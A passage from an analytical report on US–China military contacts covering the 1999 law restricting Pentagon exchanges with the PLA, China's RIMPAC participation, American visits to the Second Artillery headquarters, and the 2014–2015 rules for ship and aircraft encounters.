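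Tom DeLay, the Republican whip in the House, offered an amendment to the same bill that would replace one section with a limit on exchanges with the PLA. The opening words of his text in the Congressional Record are almost the same as those of the final law. Unlike the other amendments, which were about secrets that China might steal, DeLay's was about knowledge that American officers might hand over as hosts.

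### What the section forbids

Under the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2000* (1999), the Secretary of Defense may not authorise a contact between the armed forces and representatives of the PLA if it "would create a national security risk due to an inappropriate exposure" to any of twelve areas:

1. force projection, which means sending forces to fight far from home
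2. nuclear operations
3. advanced combat operations that combine different arms or services
4. advanced logistics
5. chemical and biological defence, and other capabilities related to weapons of mass destruction
6. surveillance and reconnaissance
7. joint warfighting experiments and other work on new ways of fighting
8. military space operations
9. other advanced capabilities of the armed forces
10. arms sales and transfers of military technology
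11. the release of classified or restricted information
12. access to a Defense Department laboratory

Search-and-rescue and humanitarian operations are exempt, and so are exercises for them.

The law bans exposure in the listed areas only if it is inappropriate and creates a risk to national security, and Congress defined neither condition. An American admiral can discuss nuclear policy with a Chinese one, which touches the second area, without exposing how American nuclear forces operate. The law also did not stop Pacific Command from inviting Chinese observers to the three-carrier exercise off Guam in 2006, although the exercise was a clear case of force projection. The Pentagon evidently thought that the PLA could watch some of it without learning anything dangerous.

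Some of the twelve areas add little to existing limits, because Congress had already banned arms sales to China in 1990 and the Pentagon's policy was to keep all its exchanges with the PLA unclassified. The ninth area, however, is broad enough to cover almost anything a host might want to hide.

The twelfth area does not cover the nuclear weapons laboratories that worried the House, because they belong to the Department of Energy. Sandia, which had admitted a Chinese delegation in the 1990s, is one of them. If the armed forces had arranged another such visit, the Secretary of Defense could still have objected under the second area.

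### Who checks

Congress attached no penalty to the section and relied on two annual reports instead. In the first, due by the end of each year, the secretary had to certify whether any contact had broken the limit. The second, due every March, had to list the questions Chinese participants had asked and describe what each side expected to gain.

Congress also asked the Pentagon for a report on which Chinese generals had visited American bases since 1993, whether they had taken part in the killings of June 1989, and which visits each side had requested and the other had refused. The Pentagon delivered it in January 2001, ten months late.

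The obvious weakness of the certification is that secretaries were judging visits they had authorised themselves. Rohrabacher and Senator Bob Smith complained in December 2001 that the Clinton administration had broken the law by letting the PLA visit Joint Forces Command in August 2000. That command ran experiments in joint warfare, which the seventh area covers. But the visit was a violation only if the guests had learned something harmful there, and a headquarters tour can reveal little more than a slide presentation. Kan suggests that someone other than the secretary could make the determination, such as the Pentagon's office for technology security.

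Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld classified the reports on military contacts with China that he sent to Congress in 2002, 2003 and 2005, so the public could not read them. The Pentagon went back to unclassified reports in 2006.

Congress has since moved the reporting and certification requirements but left the limit unchanged. In 2009 it merged the report on contacts into the annual report on China's military, and at the end of 2011 *112th Congress Public Law 81* moved the certification there too. (Kan mentions only a House proposal to abolish the certification, which Congress dropped. The move was in another part of the same act.) In the August 2025 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the section therefore contains only the limit, the twelve areas and the humanitarian exemption, in their 1999 wording. It has no expiry date.

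The certification may be less permanent than the limit. The Department of Defense issued the annual report again in December 2025, but the U.S. Congress' *H.R. 5180* (2025), introduced that September, proposed extending the reporting requirement, which suggests that it was due to expire. If the report lapses, the secretary will still have to obey the limit but may no longer have to tell Congress whether anyone has broken it.

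### How close the exchanges come

In January 2010 Admiral Robert Willard, the head of Pacific Command, told the House Armed Services Committee that he agreed with Defense Secretary Robert Gates that no exchange at the time came close to what the law would forbid.

If they were right, section 1201 was not directly stopping anything in 2010. The limit may have been generous, or American officers may have been so cautious that they never proposed a visit that might cause trouble in Congress. In the second case, the law would have had an effect that would not appear in a list of refusals. But the Pentagon had turned the PLA away from American exercises before the law existed, and would presumably have kept doing so without the law.

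American officials have disagreed about whether to relax the section. Admiral William Fallon, one of Willard's predecessors, raised the idea with a congressman in 2006. Richard Lawless told the same committee a year later that the limits should stay as they were. In 2014 General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested that Congress might loosen them, depending on how contacts with the PLA went. This doesn't contradict Willard, because between 2010 and 2014 the US Navy had gone from visits and talks to planning a large exercise with Chinese warships, and a limit that had seemed unlikely to apply was starting to matter.

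### RIMPAC

The RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii is the best test of how the law works. In June 2012 PLA officers asked Admiral Samuel Locklear, the new head of Pacific Command, why the United States had not invited their navy to that summer's exercise. American law was part of the reason. Dempsey also said that the PLA would not send senior people to the yearly meeting of defence ministers in Singapore, although other countries did.

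At first, the commander of the Pacific Fleet said only that the Chinese might one day join the disaster relief part of RIMPAC, which section 1201 exempts. But in September, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta went to China and invited its navy to take part in the 2014 exercise, not just observe it.

Four Chinese ships came: a destroyer, a frigate, an oiler and a hospital ship. The US Navy had offered them at least five kinds of activity:

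| Activity offered | Position under section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Disaster relief and military medicine | Disaster relief is exempt; medicine is too, if it is part of a humanitarian exercise |
| Search and rescue | Exempt |
| Counter-piracy | Allowed if the secretary sees no inappropriate exposure |
| Diving and salvage, with bomb disposal | The same |
| Surface warfare, limited to gunnery | The same |

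Only part of this programme fell within the exemption. For the rest, the Pentagon had to decide that Chinese sailors would learn nothing harmful. Gunnery was a fairly safe choice because every navy fires guns, and a Chinese destroyer captain was unlikely to learn much from watching Americans do it. Missiles, submarines and air defence would have been riskier, and they were not among the five activities.

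The PLA also asked the US Navy for training in boarding a ship from a helicopter when the crew resists, and the Navy refused. Navies use this technique against pirates, so the request fitted a programme that already included counter-piracy, but the PLA could also use it to seize merchant ships during a blockade of Taiwan. The refusal is probably the clearest example of the distinction Congress wanted, since the Americans were willing to practise alongside the PLA but not to teach it a new way to fight.

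Meanwhile, the Chinese navy had sent a fifth ship, an intelligence vessel that was not part of the exercise and stayed just outside Hawaii's territorial waters. Section 1201 did not cover this, because it restricts what American hosts show, not what a Chinese ship can pick up by radio from the open sea. Sending the ship was strange behavior for a guest, although American ships and aircraft regularly collect intelligence off the Chinese coast, over the PLA's objections.

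Some members of Congress had tried to prevent China's participation. In July 2013 Representative Steve Stockman proposed an amendment to ban spending on any American military exercise that included the PLA. It would have gone much further than section 1201, and the House rejected it by 137 votes to 286. Representative Randy Forbes wanted the navy to brief Congress on whether the invitation complied with the law. He also objected on grounds unrelated to secrecy, arguing that China was bullying its neighbours and should not be rewarded with a place in a prestigious exercise.

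Forbes's second argument won in the end. China took part again in 2016, but in May 2018 the Pentagon withdrew its invitation to that summer's RIMPAC because China had put missiles and jamming equipment on disputed islands in the South China Sea. A few months later, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress barred China from the exercise until the defence secretary certified, among other things, that it had removed its weapons from land it had reclaimed there. The exercise had become a reward for good behaviour, and China was excluded because of its conduct, not because of what its navy might see. The Pentagon could have limited what the Chinese navy saw by changing the programme.

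### China's complaint and the American answer

The PLA calls section 1201 an "obstacle" to military relations, one of several it lists, and wants Washington to remove it. Zhou Bo, an honorary fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, makes the case at length in *FY 2000 Defense Authorization Act Now Handicaps the US Military* (2015). He thinks nothing else has done such lasting harm to the relationship.

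Zhou's main complaint is that Washington applies the law selectively. He says that when American officers want to know about Chinese nuclear, space or cyber forces, they stress that the secretary may allow an exchange, but when Chinese officers want to see something, the Americans say that the law forbids it. Zhou calls this "politically discriminatory". He adds that the PLA can do the same by reminding American visitors that the subjects they want to discuss are "inappropriate" under US law.

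Section 1201 only lets the secretary find that an exposure would be harmless. Zhou describes this discretion as a power to waive the law, but strictly speaking the section has no waiver. The sanctions of 1990 do have one, and President Obama used it in 2010 so that a transport aircraft could land in China if needed to deal with an oil spill. The difference is small in practice because nobody outside the Pentagon has to agree with the secretary's finding, and Zhou is right that the secretary can use the law selectively. A Chinese officer who hears that a visit would be illegal cannot know whether the secretary looked into it or just didn't want to host him.

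His point about embarrassing the Americans is effective in debate, but he misreads the law, which Congress passed to protect American operations. If Chinese officers explain their own nuclear forces and the Americans mostly listen, the PLA is not exposed to those operations. Real dialogue would require the Americans to talk too, but they could talk about policy.

Under both Bush and Obama, the Pentagon answered that the law set sensible limits but did not ban contact, and that the two sides could do much more together without changing it. The record mostly supports this. Chinese officers continued to visit American bases after 1999, and Chinese ships joined RIMPAC twice. Zhou predicted that the law would probably survive because it was flexible, and it was still in force ten years later. He also predicted that the Pentagon would have to interpret it so loosely that nobody could uphold it,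 which has not happened.

However, the American answer does not address the broader Chinese point that the United States withholds things for the same reason China does. Congress had grounds for its caution, since China's 2013 defence white paper described exercises with foreign forces as a way to speed up the PLA's modernisation. But American officials who treat a Chinese general's caution as evidence of bad intentions would not accept the same interpretation of their own caution.

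The United States withholds information more openly than China does. Congress published its list after a public debate and required officials to account for what they showed and what they refused to show. A Chinese officer can look up which subjects are likely to cause difficulty, even if he can't predict the decision, while American visitors to China have had to find out by asking. But a public law that names the PLA in its title is more insulting than a quiet refusal, and it is harder to drop when relations improve because Congress would have to vote to repeal it.

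Repeal might therefore please Beijing without changing much, because the secretary could still refuse any visit. American officers could no longer use the law as an excuse for refusing access, and the PLA could no longer complain about it.

### Whom the law binds

The limit applies to the Secretary of Defense, and through the secretary to the armed forces, in dealings with PLA representatives. It does not apply to the State Department, universities or members of Congress, who may invite PLA delegations to the Capitol. It also does not apply to allied forces that use American weapons. When the Pentagon warned in 2013 that the PLA might learn about such weapons by exercising with those forces, it cited the 1990 sanctions and the law on arms exports.

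Section 1201 does not cover private AI companies either. Its twelfth area applies only to Defense Department laboratories, so the law would not stop a company from inviting Chinese engineers, or even a PLA officer, to its offices. Export controls might still restrict what the company could show them.

The section would matter if the Pentagon itself dealt with the PLA on AI, for example by showing Chinese officers how American forces use it to choose targets or analyse satellite images. The secretary would have to consider at least the sixth and ninth areas. Such a demonstration would probably fail the test, but a discussion of what could go wrong with these systems might well pass.

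Civilian visitors are harder to classify because Congress did not define a "representative" of the PLA. An official from China's science ministry is clearly not a representative. A researcher at a PLA university probably is, but the status of a researcher at a civilian university with a military contract is debatable.

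## American visits to China's missile force headquarters

Congress put nuclear operations second on its list of subjects the PLA should not learn about, and the PLA guards its own nuclear operations at least as closely. Yet it let three American delegations into the headquarters of its missile force, the Second Artillery, at Qinghe, north of Beijing. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld visited in 2005, Representative Ike Skelton in 2007 and Defense Secretary Robert Gates in 2011. General Jing Zhiyuan, the force's commander, received all three. The hosts talked with the Americans and presented slides, but no public account shows that the visitors saw an operations room, a launcher or a warhead.

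### Rumsfeld and the empty guest book

Asharq Al-Awsat (2005) reported that American officials had asked repeatedly for a visit before the PLA agreed. When Rumsfeld arrived on 19 October 2005, Jing told him that no foreigner had entered the headquarters in its 39 years. The news agency AP reported that Rumsfeld signed a large new guest book with no other names in it.

Jing's operations chief, Senior Colonel Kang Honggui, then gave a presentation on how the force was organised and how it trained. He did not say how many missiles it had. Jing repeated that China would not use nuclear weapons first and called it "completely groundless" to suggest that China was targeting other countries. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he added that China had agreed in 2000 not to target anyone. Nobody outside the force could check what its missiles were targeting, and a missile crew can change the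 targets.

Jing was partly answering Zhu Chenghu's nuclear threats of that July. According to a Reuters report quoted by the arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis in *2ND Artillery Launches PP Assault*, he told Rumsfeld that his seat on the Central Military Commission put him "in a position to clarify this issue". Jing had far more authority than Zhu, so his statement was probably the most useful signal any of the three delegations heard, though it was still only a promise.

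Rumsfeld also asked to see the national command centre in the Western Hills outside Beijing. The PLA refused, as it had refused Cohen in 1998.

Rumsfeld's aides said afterwards that the visit to Qinghe had given them valuable insights, but did not say what they were. A Pentagon official told Reuters that the visit showed a "willingness to engage, albeit gingerly."

### Skelton's questions

Skelton, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, came on 27 August 2007 with six other members of Congress. It is unclear who proposed the visit. The conversation is much better documented than the other two, because WikiLeaks later published a confidential cable about it, U.S. Embassy Beijing's *China Nuclear Force Commander Reiterates "No First Use" Policy to Codel Skelton* (2007). ("Codel" is short for congressional delegation.)

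Another operations officer, Senior Colonel Li Longhu, gave the slide presentation this time. He named five types of nuclear missile (the DF-3, DF-4, DF-5, DF-21 and DF-31) and two conventional types (the DF-11 and DF-15). The Pentagon already knew these names, but the PLA left such names out of its 2008 white paper, so it was telling visiting Americans something it would not print for its own public.

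Jing said the Second Artillery took its orders directly from the Central Military Commission, and that three people jointly signed them: the commander, the chief of staff and the political commissar, who represented the Communist Party. Even Jing had to apply for permission to enter a launch site, where his own staff escorted him. He called an accidental or unauthorised launch "definitely impossible". This was useful to Americans who worried that one Chinese officer might start a nuclear war, although they had only Jing's word for it.

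Jing was less forthcoming about the force itself. Madeleine Bordallo, the delegate from Guam, asked why China was making nuclear weapons in large numbers. Jing replied that the danger came from the people who controlled such weapons, not from the weapons themselves. Randy Forbes, who later opposed China's invitation to RIMPAC, asked how modernisation was affecting the force's priorities, and Jing answered that China's military budget was only a tenth of America's. When Jeff Flake raised the hundreds of missiles facing Taiwan, Jing said that they targeted independence forces and that deploying them did not mean China would use them.

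Skelton asked Jing what he worried might go wrong. Jing said that superiors trusted their subordinates, and he would not be a competent commander if he lacked confidence in his junior officers. An American missile commander might have given visiting Chinese legislators a similar answer.

The cable mentions only one place inside the headquarters, the "meeting hall" that the delegation was leaving when Jing called on the two countries to maintain world peace together.

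### Gates and Liang

The PLA froze many contacts in early 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan and declined to host Gates that June. It received him seven months later, just over a week before President Hu Jintao's state visit to Washington (Glaser 2011, *Pomp and Substance*).

On 10 January 2011 Gates met Defence Minister Liang Guanglie and proposed a regular dialogue on nuclear weapons, missile defence, space and cyber operations. The U.S. Department of Defense's transcript, *Joint Press Conference with Secretary Gates and General Liang from Beijing, China* (2011), shows that the two men described the result differently. Gates said he was pleased that the Chinese would "consider and study" the idea. After the moderator had called for the last question, Liang broke in to say that the two countries already had quite a number of dialogues, including yearly defence talks, and said of Gates's proposal,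 "we are studying that."

John Tkacik, a former State Department official, told The Washington Times (2011) that "consider and study" was diplomatic language for "no way, no how." Gates told reporters the next day that the Chinese were taking the proposal seriously. Liang was much quicker to agree to talks on safety at sea and to possible cooperation on disaster relief and piracy, from which the Americans would learn little about China's missiles.

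The day before the PLA flew a stealth fighter, reporters also asked Liang whether China was building weapons to counter the United States. He said the PLA was "at least two to three decades" behind the armed forces of advanced countries.

### The J-20

Photographs of the new fighter, the J-20, taxiing at an airfield in Chengdu had appeared online before Gates landed, apparently taken from outside the fence. On 11 January, while Gates was meeting Hu and other leaders, Chinese state media published pictures of what they said was its first flight.

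Gates asked Hu about the test flight. According to Glaser, Hu seemed caught off guard and asked Liang whether it had taken place. Later in the meeting, Hu confirmed the flight and said that it was planned in advance and had nothing to do with the visit. Guan Youfei, a defence ministry official, called the test routine.

American analysts disagreed about whether the test was a deliberate show of force or the result of poor coordination between the PLA and civilian leaders. Hu's surprise suggests poor coordination, at least at the top, because a leader trying to intimidate a visitor would gain little by appearing not to know what his air force was doing. But some officers could have chosen the date as a message without telling him, or he could have known about the aircraft but not the date. China's state media insisted that the timing was a coincidence but did not respond to the Pentagon's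 suggestion that the military had concealed the test from Hu, according to The New York Times' *Test Unrelated to Gates Visit, China Says* (2011).

The flight fits Kardon's view that the PLA is more willing to show its capabilities than to share information about them. Gates probably learned more about Chinese weapons from that week's photographs than from anything on his official programme.

### Whether Gates toured a command centre

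Gates went to Qinghe on the morning of 12 January, at his own request, according to Guan. AFP's *US defence chief hails 'successful' China visit* (2011) opened by reporting that he had "toured China's nuclear command centre". That phrase suggests a room with screens and officers on watch.

Gates described nothing like that when he spoke to reporters on the Great Wall later the same day. The transcript, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Media Availability with Secretary Gates at the Great Wall of China* (2011), records only "very candid conversations". When a reporter asked whether he had learned anything about China's nuclear strategy, Gates said they had discussed it, along with the no-first-use policy, command and control, and China's general approach to conflict. He called the conversation "pretty open" and did not mention seeing any equipment.

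The Chinese account matches his. *Gates visits nuclear center* (Cheng, 2011), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted the defence ministry as saying that Jing had briefed Gates on nuclear policy and strategy and that the two sides had exchanged views. Cheng also wrote that Gates had visited the "command center", but used the phrase as another name for the Second Artillery and its headquarters. AFP may have meant the same thing, since it also reported that China had turned down American requests to tour other sensitive command posts. There is no evidence that Gates saw anything that neither government wanted to mention, though he could have.

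The PLA does not seem to have expected much from the meeting. Kan reports that it issued a press statement to "sum up" Gates's trip before he had met Jing. Officials who thought Jing might say something new would probably have waited, though a press office might also do this to meet a deadline, and the ministry did put out its statement about Jing's briefing afterwards.

Chinese media gave the visit more weight. Beijing Review (2011) called it a highlight of the trip and noted that Gates was only the third senior American official to enter the headquarters. Luo Yuan told China Daily that it showed China's sincerity, and repeated his view that purpose matters more than capability. The visit was a success by that standard, because Gates asked about nuclear strategy and the commander explained it, but it was much less useful for learning how many missiles China was building.

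### Jing's invitation to Nebraska

The United States wanted Jing to make a return visit to Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces from Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. President Bush asked Hu in April 2006 to send him, and Hu agreed, according to the *Washington Times* report. A Pentagon official discussed the invitation in Beijing that June, but Jing declined to schedule a trip. In August 2007 he told Skelton that a visit would help to build "strategic trust", but did not give a date.

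At the Great Wall, Gates announced that Jing had accepted the invitation to visit Strategic Command. Garamone (2011) reported in *Gates says China relations ready for next level*, written for the Pentagon's news service, that the trip would take place later that year. The Chinese press attributed the news of Jing's acceptance to Gates. A week later the two governments published a joint statement from Hu's visit to Washington, which mentioned neither a trip to Strategic Command nor a strategic dialogue. On 27 April the PLA's spokesman would not acknowledge that China was even considering either one.

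The Second Artillery's political commissar, Zhang Haiyang, came to the United States in May 2011 with a delegation led by General Chen Bingde, chief of the PLA's General Staff. By Jing's account, the commissar was one of the three people who signed the force's orders. The delegation saw destroyers at Norfolk, watched training at Fort Stewart in Georgia and went to two bases in the western desert, but Kan does not list a stop at Offutt.

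Kan's record, which ends in October 2014, also lists no visit to Strategic Command by Jing or by General Wei Fenghe, who replaced Jing in 2012. No commander of the force is known to have visited in the eight years after Hu agreed to send one.

But the PLA had sent somebody more senior. General Xu Caihou, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, visited Strategic Command on 28 October 2009 and was welcomed by its head, General Kevin Chilton. Kan describes the visit as brief and the first of its kind by the PLA. AFP later called it equivalent to the Gates visit.

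This favored the Americans in rank, since Xu outranked Jing and Gates called Xu his counterpart. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Pentagon presented Xu's whole trip as reciprocating Gates's 2007 visit to China. But Xu was a career political officer, so he was less able than Jing to discuss how missile crews are trained or how a launch order reaches them. Offutt was also one stop on a tour that included the Naval Academy, an aircraft carrier in San Diego and Pacific Command.

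There is also no public account of what Chilton showed Xu. Chilton would have been careful because of Section 1201, and the photograph of the two generals on the US Air Force's website proves only that Xu was there. Americans who complain that they saw only a meeting room at Qinghe would need evidence that Xu saw more at Offutt.

Jing's absence is harder to explain than his caution at home. American defence officials told *The Washington Times* that the PLA feared nuclear talks would reveal information useful for targeting its forces. That is a good reason to keep Americans away from launch sites, but in Nebraska Jing would have revealed only what he chose to say. Kan suggests another reason, that the PLA saw the Second Artillery as an operational unit with no part in discussing policy, but Jing had discussed policy with all three American delegations.

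A likelier worry is that a detailed briefing at Strategic Command would have given the Americans a strong claim to one in return. Jing had been able to decide how much to answer at Qinghe, but after such a briefing the next American visitor might have expected more than slides.

### Official nuclear talks

Jing could also leave nuclear talks to others, and the PLA was slow to hold any. Bush and Hu agreed in 2006 that their governments should discuss nuclear arms, but a year later the PLA still would not set a date. Gates pressed for a dialogue when he visited Beijing in November 2007. The next month Yang Zhiguo, a deputy chief of staff of the Second Artillery, joined the Chinese delegation to the annual defence talks in Washington.

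The United States and China held their first talks devoted to nuclear strategy and policy in Washington on 21 and 22 April 2008, at what they called the "experts" level. The Pentagon reported to Congress in August 2010 that the PLA had not agreed to another round. A Pentagon agency continued to sponsor semi-official meetings.

In May 2010 the PLA declined a briefing on the new American nuclear policy review. That December it accepted one in Washington, with the same content American allies had received, and gave a briefing on its own strategy and modernisation. Tkacik thought such one-sided briefings made real talks less likely, because the PLA was getting information without giving any in return. That worry is reasonable for information China could not get elsewhere, but the United States had already published the nuclear review.

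In May 2011 the two governments opened a Strategic Security Dialogue, which both PLA officers and Chinese diplomats attended. The Pentagon said it had grown out of Gates's proposal, so Tkacik was wrong to call the answer a flat no. But the participants discussed cyber and maritime disputes, while Gates's list had begun with nuclear weapons and missile defence. Nuclear policy was on the agenda of the annual defence talks in December 2012, along with North Korea, the Middle East and half a dozen other subjects.

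In November 2023 the two governments held arms control talks in Washington, with diplomats leading both delegations. China suspended the talks in July 2024, before a second round, and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. The military talks of 2026 dealt with other subjects.

### Why Qinghe did not become a regular stop

For a few years, regular contact with the missile force looked possible. In June 2008 a group of senior American enlisted personnel toured the force's school for non-commissioned officers in Wuhan. Six months after Gates's trip, Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, met Jing and saw a real weapon, though not a nuclear one. It was a DF-11 short-range missile, which Americans call the CSS-7, one of the two conventional types on Li's slide.

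Kan records no further visits to Qinghe. The PLA continued to give American visitors new access, but to ships and aircraft. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta went aboard a frigate and a submarine in 2012, General Martin Dempsey saw attack helicopters in 2013, and Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel toured the aircraft carrier *Liaoning* in 2014. All three visits to Qinghe had taken place under Jing, who was perhaps more willing to receive Americans than his successor. The PLA may also have found a carrier easier to show, because a visitor could tour it without asking about nuclear policy.

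The Americans had little to bargain with if they wanted another visit. The man in charge had already given them the no-first-use pledge three times and had avoided their remaining questions, which were about numbers and future plans. Another visit would have been worth much more if the two sides had agreed beforehand on one new thing for the host to explain, such as how the force guarded against a false warning of attack. Neither government seems to have proposed this.

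## Rules of behaviour for military encounters, compared with disclosure

The PLA was slow to hold nuclear talks, but by 2015 it had signed detailed rules for encounters between Chinese and American ships and aircraft. These rules require almost no disclosure. In its 2014 and 2015 agreements with the United States, China accepted rules of conduct more readily than openness about its forces, but that does not establish a general preference. It had resisted rules of conduct for years before then, and it had already made a disclosure agreement with Russia of a kind it has not made with the United States.

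### The talks of 1998 and the collision of 2001

The usual model for rules of this kind is the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union concluded in 1972. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber had crashed while flying dangerously low near an American aircraft carrier off Norway. In the agreement, the two governments listed forbidden manoeuvres, agreed on signals and promised three to five days' warning of hazardous activities on the high seas, according to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Hawaii.

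The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which Defense Secretary William Cohen signed in Beijing in January 1998, has no rules of behaviour for military encounters. Kan sums it up as an agreement "to talk about talking". It requires the two militaries to meet once a year, supported by working groups, and allows special meetings if needed. They agree on each agenda beforehand and keep the substance of the meetings confidential.

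It is unclear which side wanted such a limited agreement. Alberque and colleagues write that China refused to negotiate on the Soviet model because that model implied hostility. But Randall Schriver, a former Pentagon official, recalled that Washington had avoided the name "incidents at sea" because of its Cold War connotations. In 2011 the head of the US Navy, Admiral Gary Roughead, still opposed a special agreement with the Chinese navy, partly because it would evoke the relationship with the Soviet Union.

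In 2000, Schriver called the MMCA a success. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese F-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea, more than 75 miles from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died. The EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the PLA held its 24 crew members for 11 days. Jiang Zemin, China's leader, demanded an apology and compensation. The United States did not get the damaged aircraft back until July.

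China accused the American pilot of turning into the fighter. Kraska and Pedrozo reject this in *The US-China Arrangement for Air-to-Air Encounters Weakens International Law*. The accusation is hard to believe because a large, slow aircraft would struggle to hit a jet fighter that was keeping its distance. According to Kan, Chinese pilots had begun intercepting American flights aggressively in December 2000. So the danger had been visible for about four months, and a duty to hold talks had not removed it.

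The talks did not help after the collision either. The American ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had once told a Chinese naval officer that he wished he had had the officer's telephone number during the Taiwan Strait crisis. When Prueher called the foreign ministry and the PLA, they would not answer or return his calls.

At an MMCA meeting in Honolulu in October 2010, American officers complained about unsafe Chinese manoeuvres. The PLA rejected the idea that there could be an accident, arguing that any collision would be America's fault if American ships and aircraft kept coming.

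### A code that China first refused

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea came from the Western Pacific Naval Symposium, a biennial meeting of the region's navies. In 2012 China was the only country to reject the code. Ding Yiping, a deputy commander of the Chinese navy, objected that the word "code" suggested a legally binding agreement, according to the naval analyst Le Mière (2014). In April 2014 China hosted the symposium in Qingdao, and all 21 members approved the code. It was voluntary but still had "code" in its title, so Ding's objection to the word cannot have been the whole reason for China's refusal.

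The code is mostly ordinary seamanship. Zhao (2014), in *CUES and Its Significance to Maritime Safety*, a presentation from the PLA's National Defense University, explains that warships should keep a safe speed and a distance that suits the visibility and their performance. Zhou (2014), in *Avoiding Incidents at Sea*, adds that they should not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars, which guide weapons to a target. The code covers only navies, and China has taken the view that it does not apply to its coast guard.

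### The 2014 memoranda and their annexes

In June 2013 Xi proposed to President Obama that their militaries negotiate over how to notify each other of major activities and how to behave at sea and in the air. Working groups met five times between July and November 2014. During those months a Chinese J-11 fighter made several very close passes around an American P-8 patrol aircraft off Hainan. In *MOUs*, Dutton (2015) thinks this incident pushed Washington to get results. Obama and Xi announced two memoranda that November.

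The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014), which covers military encounters between China and the United States, relies on existing conventions about the law of the sea, collisions and civil aviation. An annex sets out rules for ships. A supplement with the same title (U.S. Department of Defense, 2015) added rules for aircraft in September 2015.

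The two governments left their main legal dispute open. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, which extends 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the United States rejects the claim. Zlomek (2021) points out in *The Siren's Song of Coast Guard Behavioral Norms in the Western Pacific* that they adopted the rules "without prejudice" to either view.

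The other memorandum has a misleading name. A news report in the Lincoln Daily News stated that the agreements required each country to notify the other of major military activities, including exercises. The text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), contains no such requirement. The two sides only "affirm their aspiration to establish a voluntary foundation" for notifications, and they attached two annexes:

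- Under the annex on policy and strategy, each side intends to brief the other voluntarily on speeches, white papers and similar publications. Either may ask to meet the authors.
- Under the annex on exercises, each side may invite the other to watch. The host sends a written invitation at least eight weeks ahead and decides on the programme.

Neither side may pass on what it learns without the other's written consent, and either can leave the arrangement by giving written notice.

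A third annex, on military crises, followed in 2015 and covers the defence telephone link. According to the text on the USC US-China Institute's website, the side that wants a call should normally give 48 hours' notice, state its reason and name the officials. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours. In a crisis the caller can skip the notice period. The reply may be no, so a government could refuse every call and still follow the procedure.

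### One encounter under the rules

If an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate meet unexpectedly off Hainan, both captains should keep to a safe speed and distance. They should first make contact by radio and explain what they intend to do, adding flags, lights or sound signals if visibility is poor. gCaptain's *Pacific Accord on Maritime Code Could Help Prevent Conflicts* describes a draft of the maritime code, obtained by Reuters, that also listed English phrases and specified green, yellow and red flares for different situations.

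A Chinese fighter then flies out to inspect the P-8. *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters* (Glaser, 2015) gives the best public summary of the air rules. The two crews should identify themselves and announce their manoeuvres in English on an international distress frequency, without insults or rude gestures. The fighter pilot should keep a safe separation and approach at a controlled speed. The P-8's pilot should avoid reckless manoeuvres. Neither should interfere with aircraft taking off from or landing on a ship, or use a laser that could hurt people or damage equipment.

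At the end of an encounter, each side knows who the other was and where it was heading, but neither has had to explain its mission or reveal what its sensors recorded.

The 2014 intercept would clearly have broken these rules. The J-11's pilot crossed in front of the P-8 with the fighter's belly towards it, apparently to show off the weapons, and so could not see the P-8. Later the pilot rolled over the P-8 and came within 45 feet of it. Other cases are less clear because the rules give no minimum distance. On 15 September 2015, the day the first signatory signed the air rules, a Chinese fighter came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance aircraft. Glaser thinks it is sensible to let the safe distance depend on circumstances, but worries that this leaves split-second decisions to Chinese pilots who often lack experience.

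Pilots can also stay silent. Kraska and Pedrozo note that the two sides encouraged communication but specified that nobody was obliged to communicate. Several rules apply only "if mission permits". Americans might use this exception too. In Glaser's example, an American bomber crew crossing China's air defence identification zone to assert freedom of navigation would probably not answer a Chinese interceptor.

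### Sorting conduct from disclosure

| Provision | What it concerns | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MMCA meetings (1998) | Talks on safety | The sides must meet |
| Encounters code (2014) | Conduct, with public warnings of dangerous activities | Voluntary |
| Rules for ships (2014) and aircraft (2015) | Conduct | Voluntary, though partly based on binding conventions |
| Policy and strategy briefings (2014) | Disclosure, mainly of intentions | Voluntary |
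| Observing exercises (2014) | Disclosure of capabilities | Voluntary, with the host in control |
| Crisis calls (2015) | Disclosure of whatever the caller chooses | Voluntary |
| Notice of missile launches | Disclosure of capabilities | Proposed by Washington, not agreed |
| Notice of US arms sales to Taiwan | Disclosure of plans | Wanted by some PLA officers, not agreed |
| Rules for coast guards | Conduct | Promised in 2015, not agreed by 2021 |

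The only firm duty in any of the US–Chinese agreements is to attend the MMCA meetings. China accepted some disclosure in 2014, but only kinds it could control completely. It could brief Americans on a white paper they had already read, or invite them to an exercise of its choice.

Advance notice of missile launches would have been more demanding. In 2014 the White House made it a priority for a further annex. China never agreed, and Alberque and colleagues found no US–Chinese agreement on launch notices as of May 2026. They suggest that China feared American intelligence would use the notices to know when to watch, and that they would draw attention to how often China tests missiles. In 2021 it tested more ballistic missiles than the rest of the world combined.

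The United States also refused to give China early notice of American arms sales to Taiwan. Some PLA officers said privately that China wanted this notice, according to *In Confidence*, an article from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative. Early notice would have given Beijing time to campaign against a sale.

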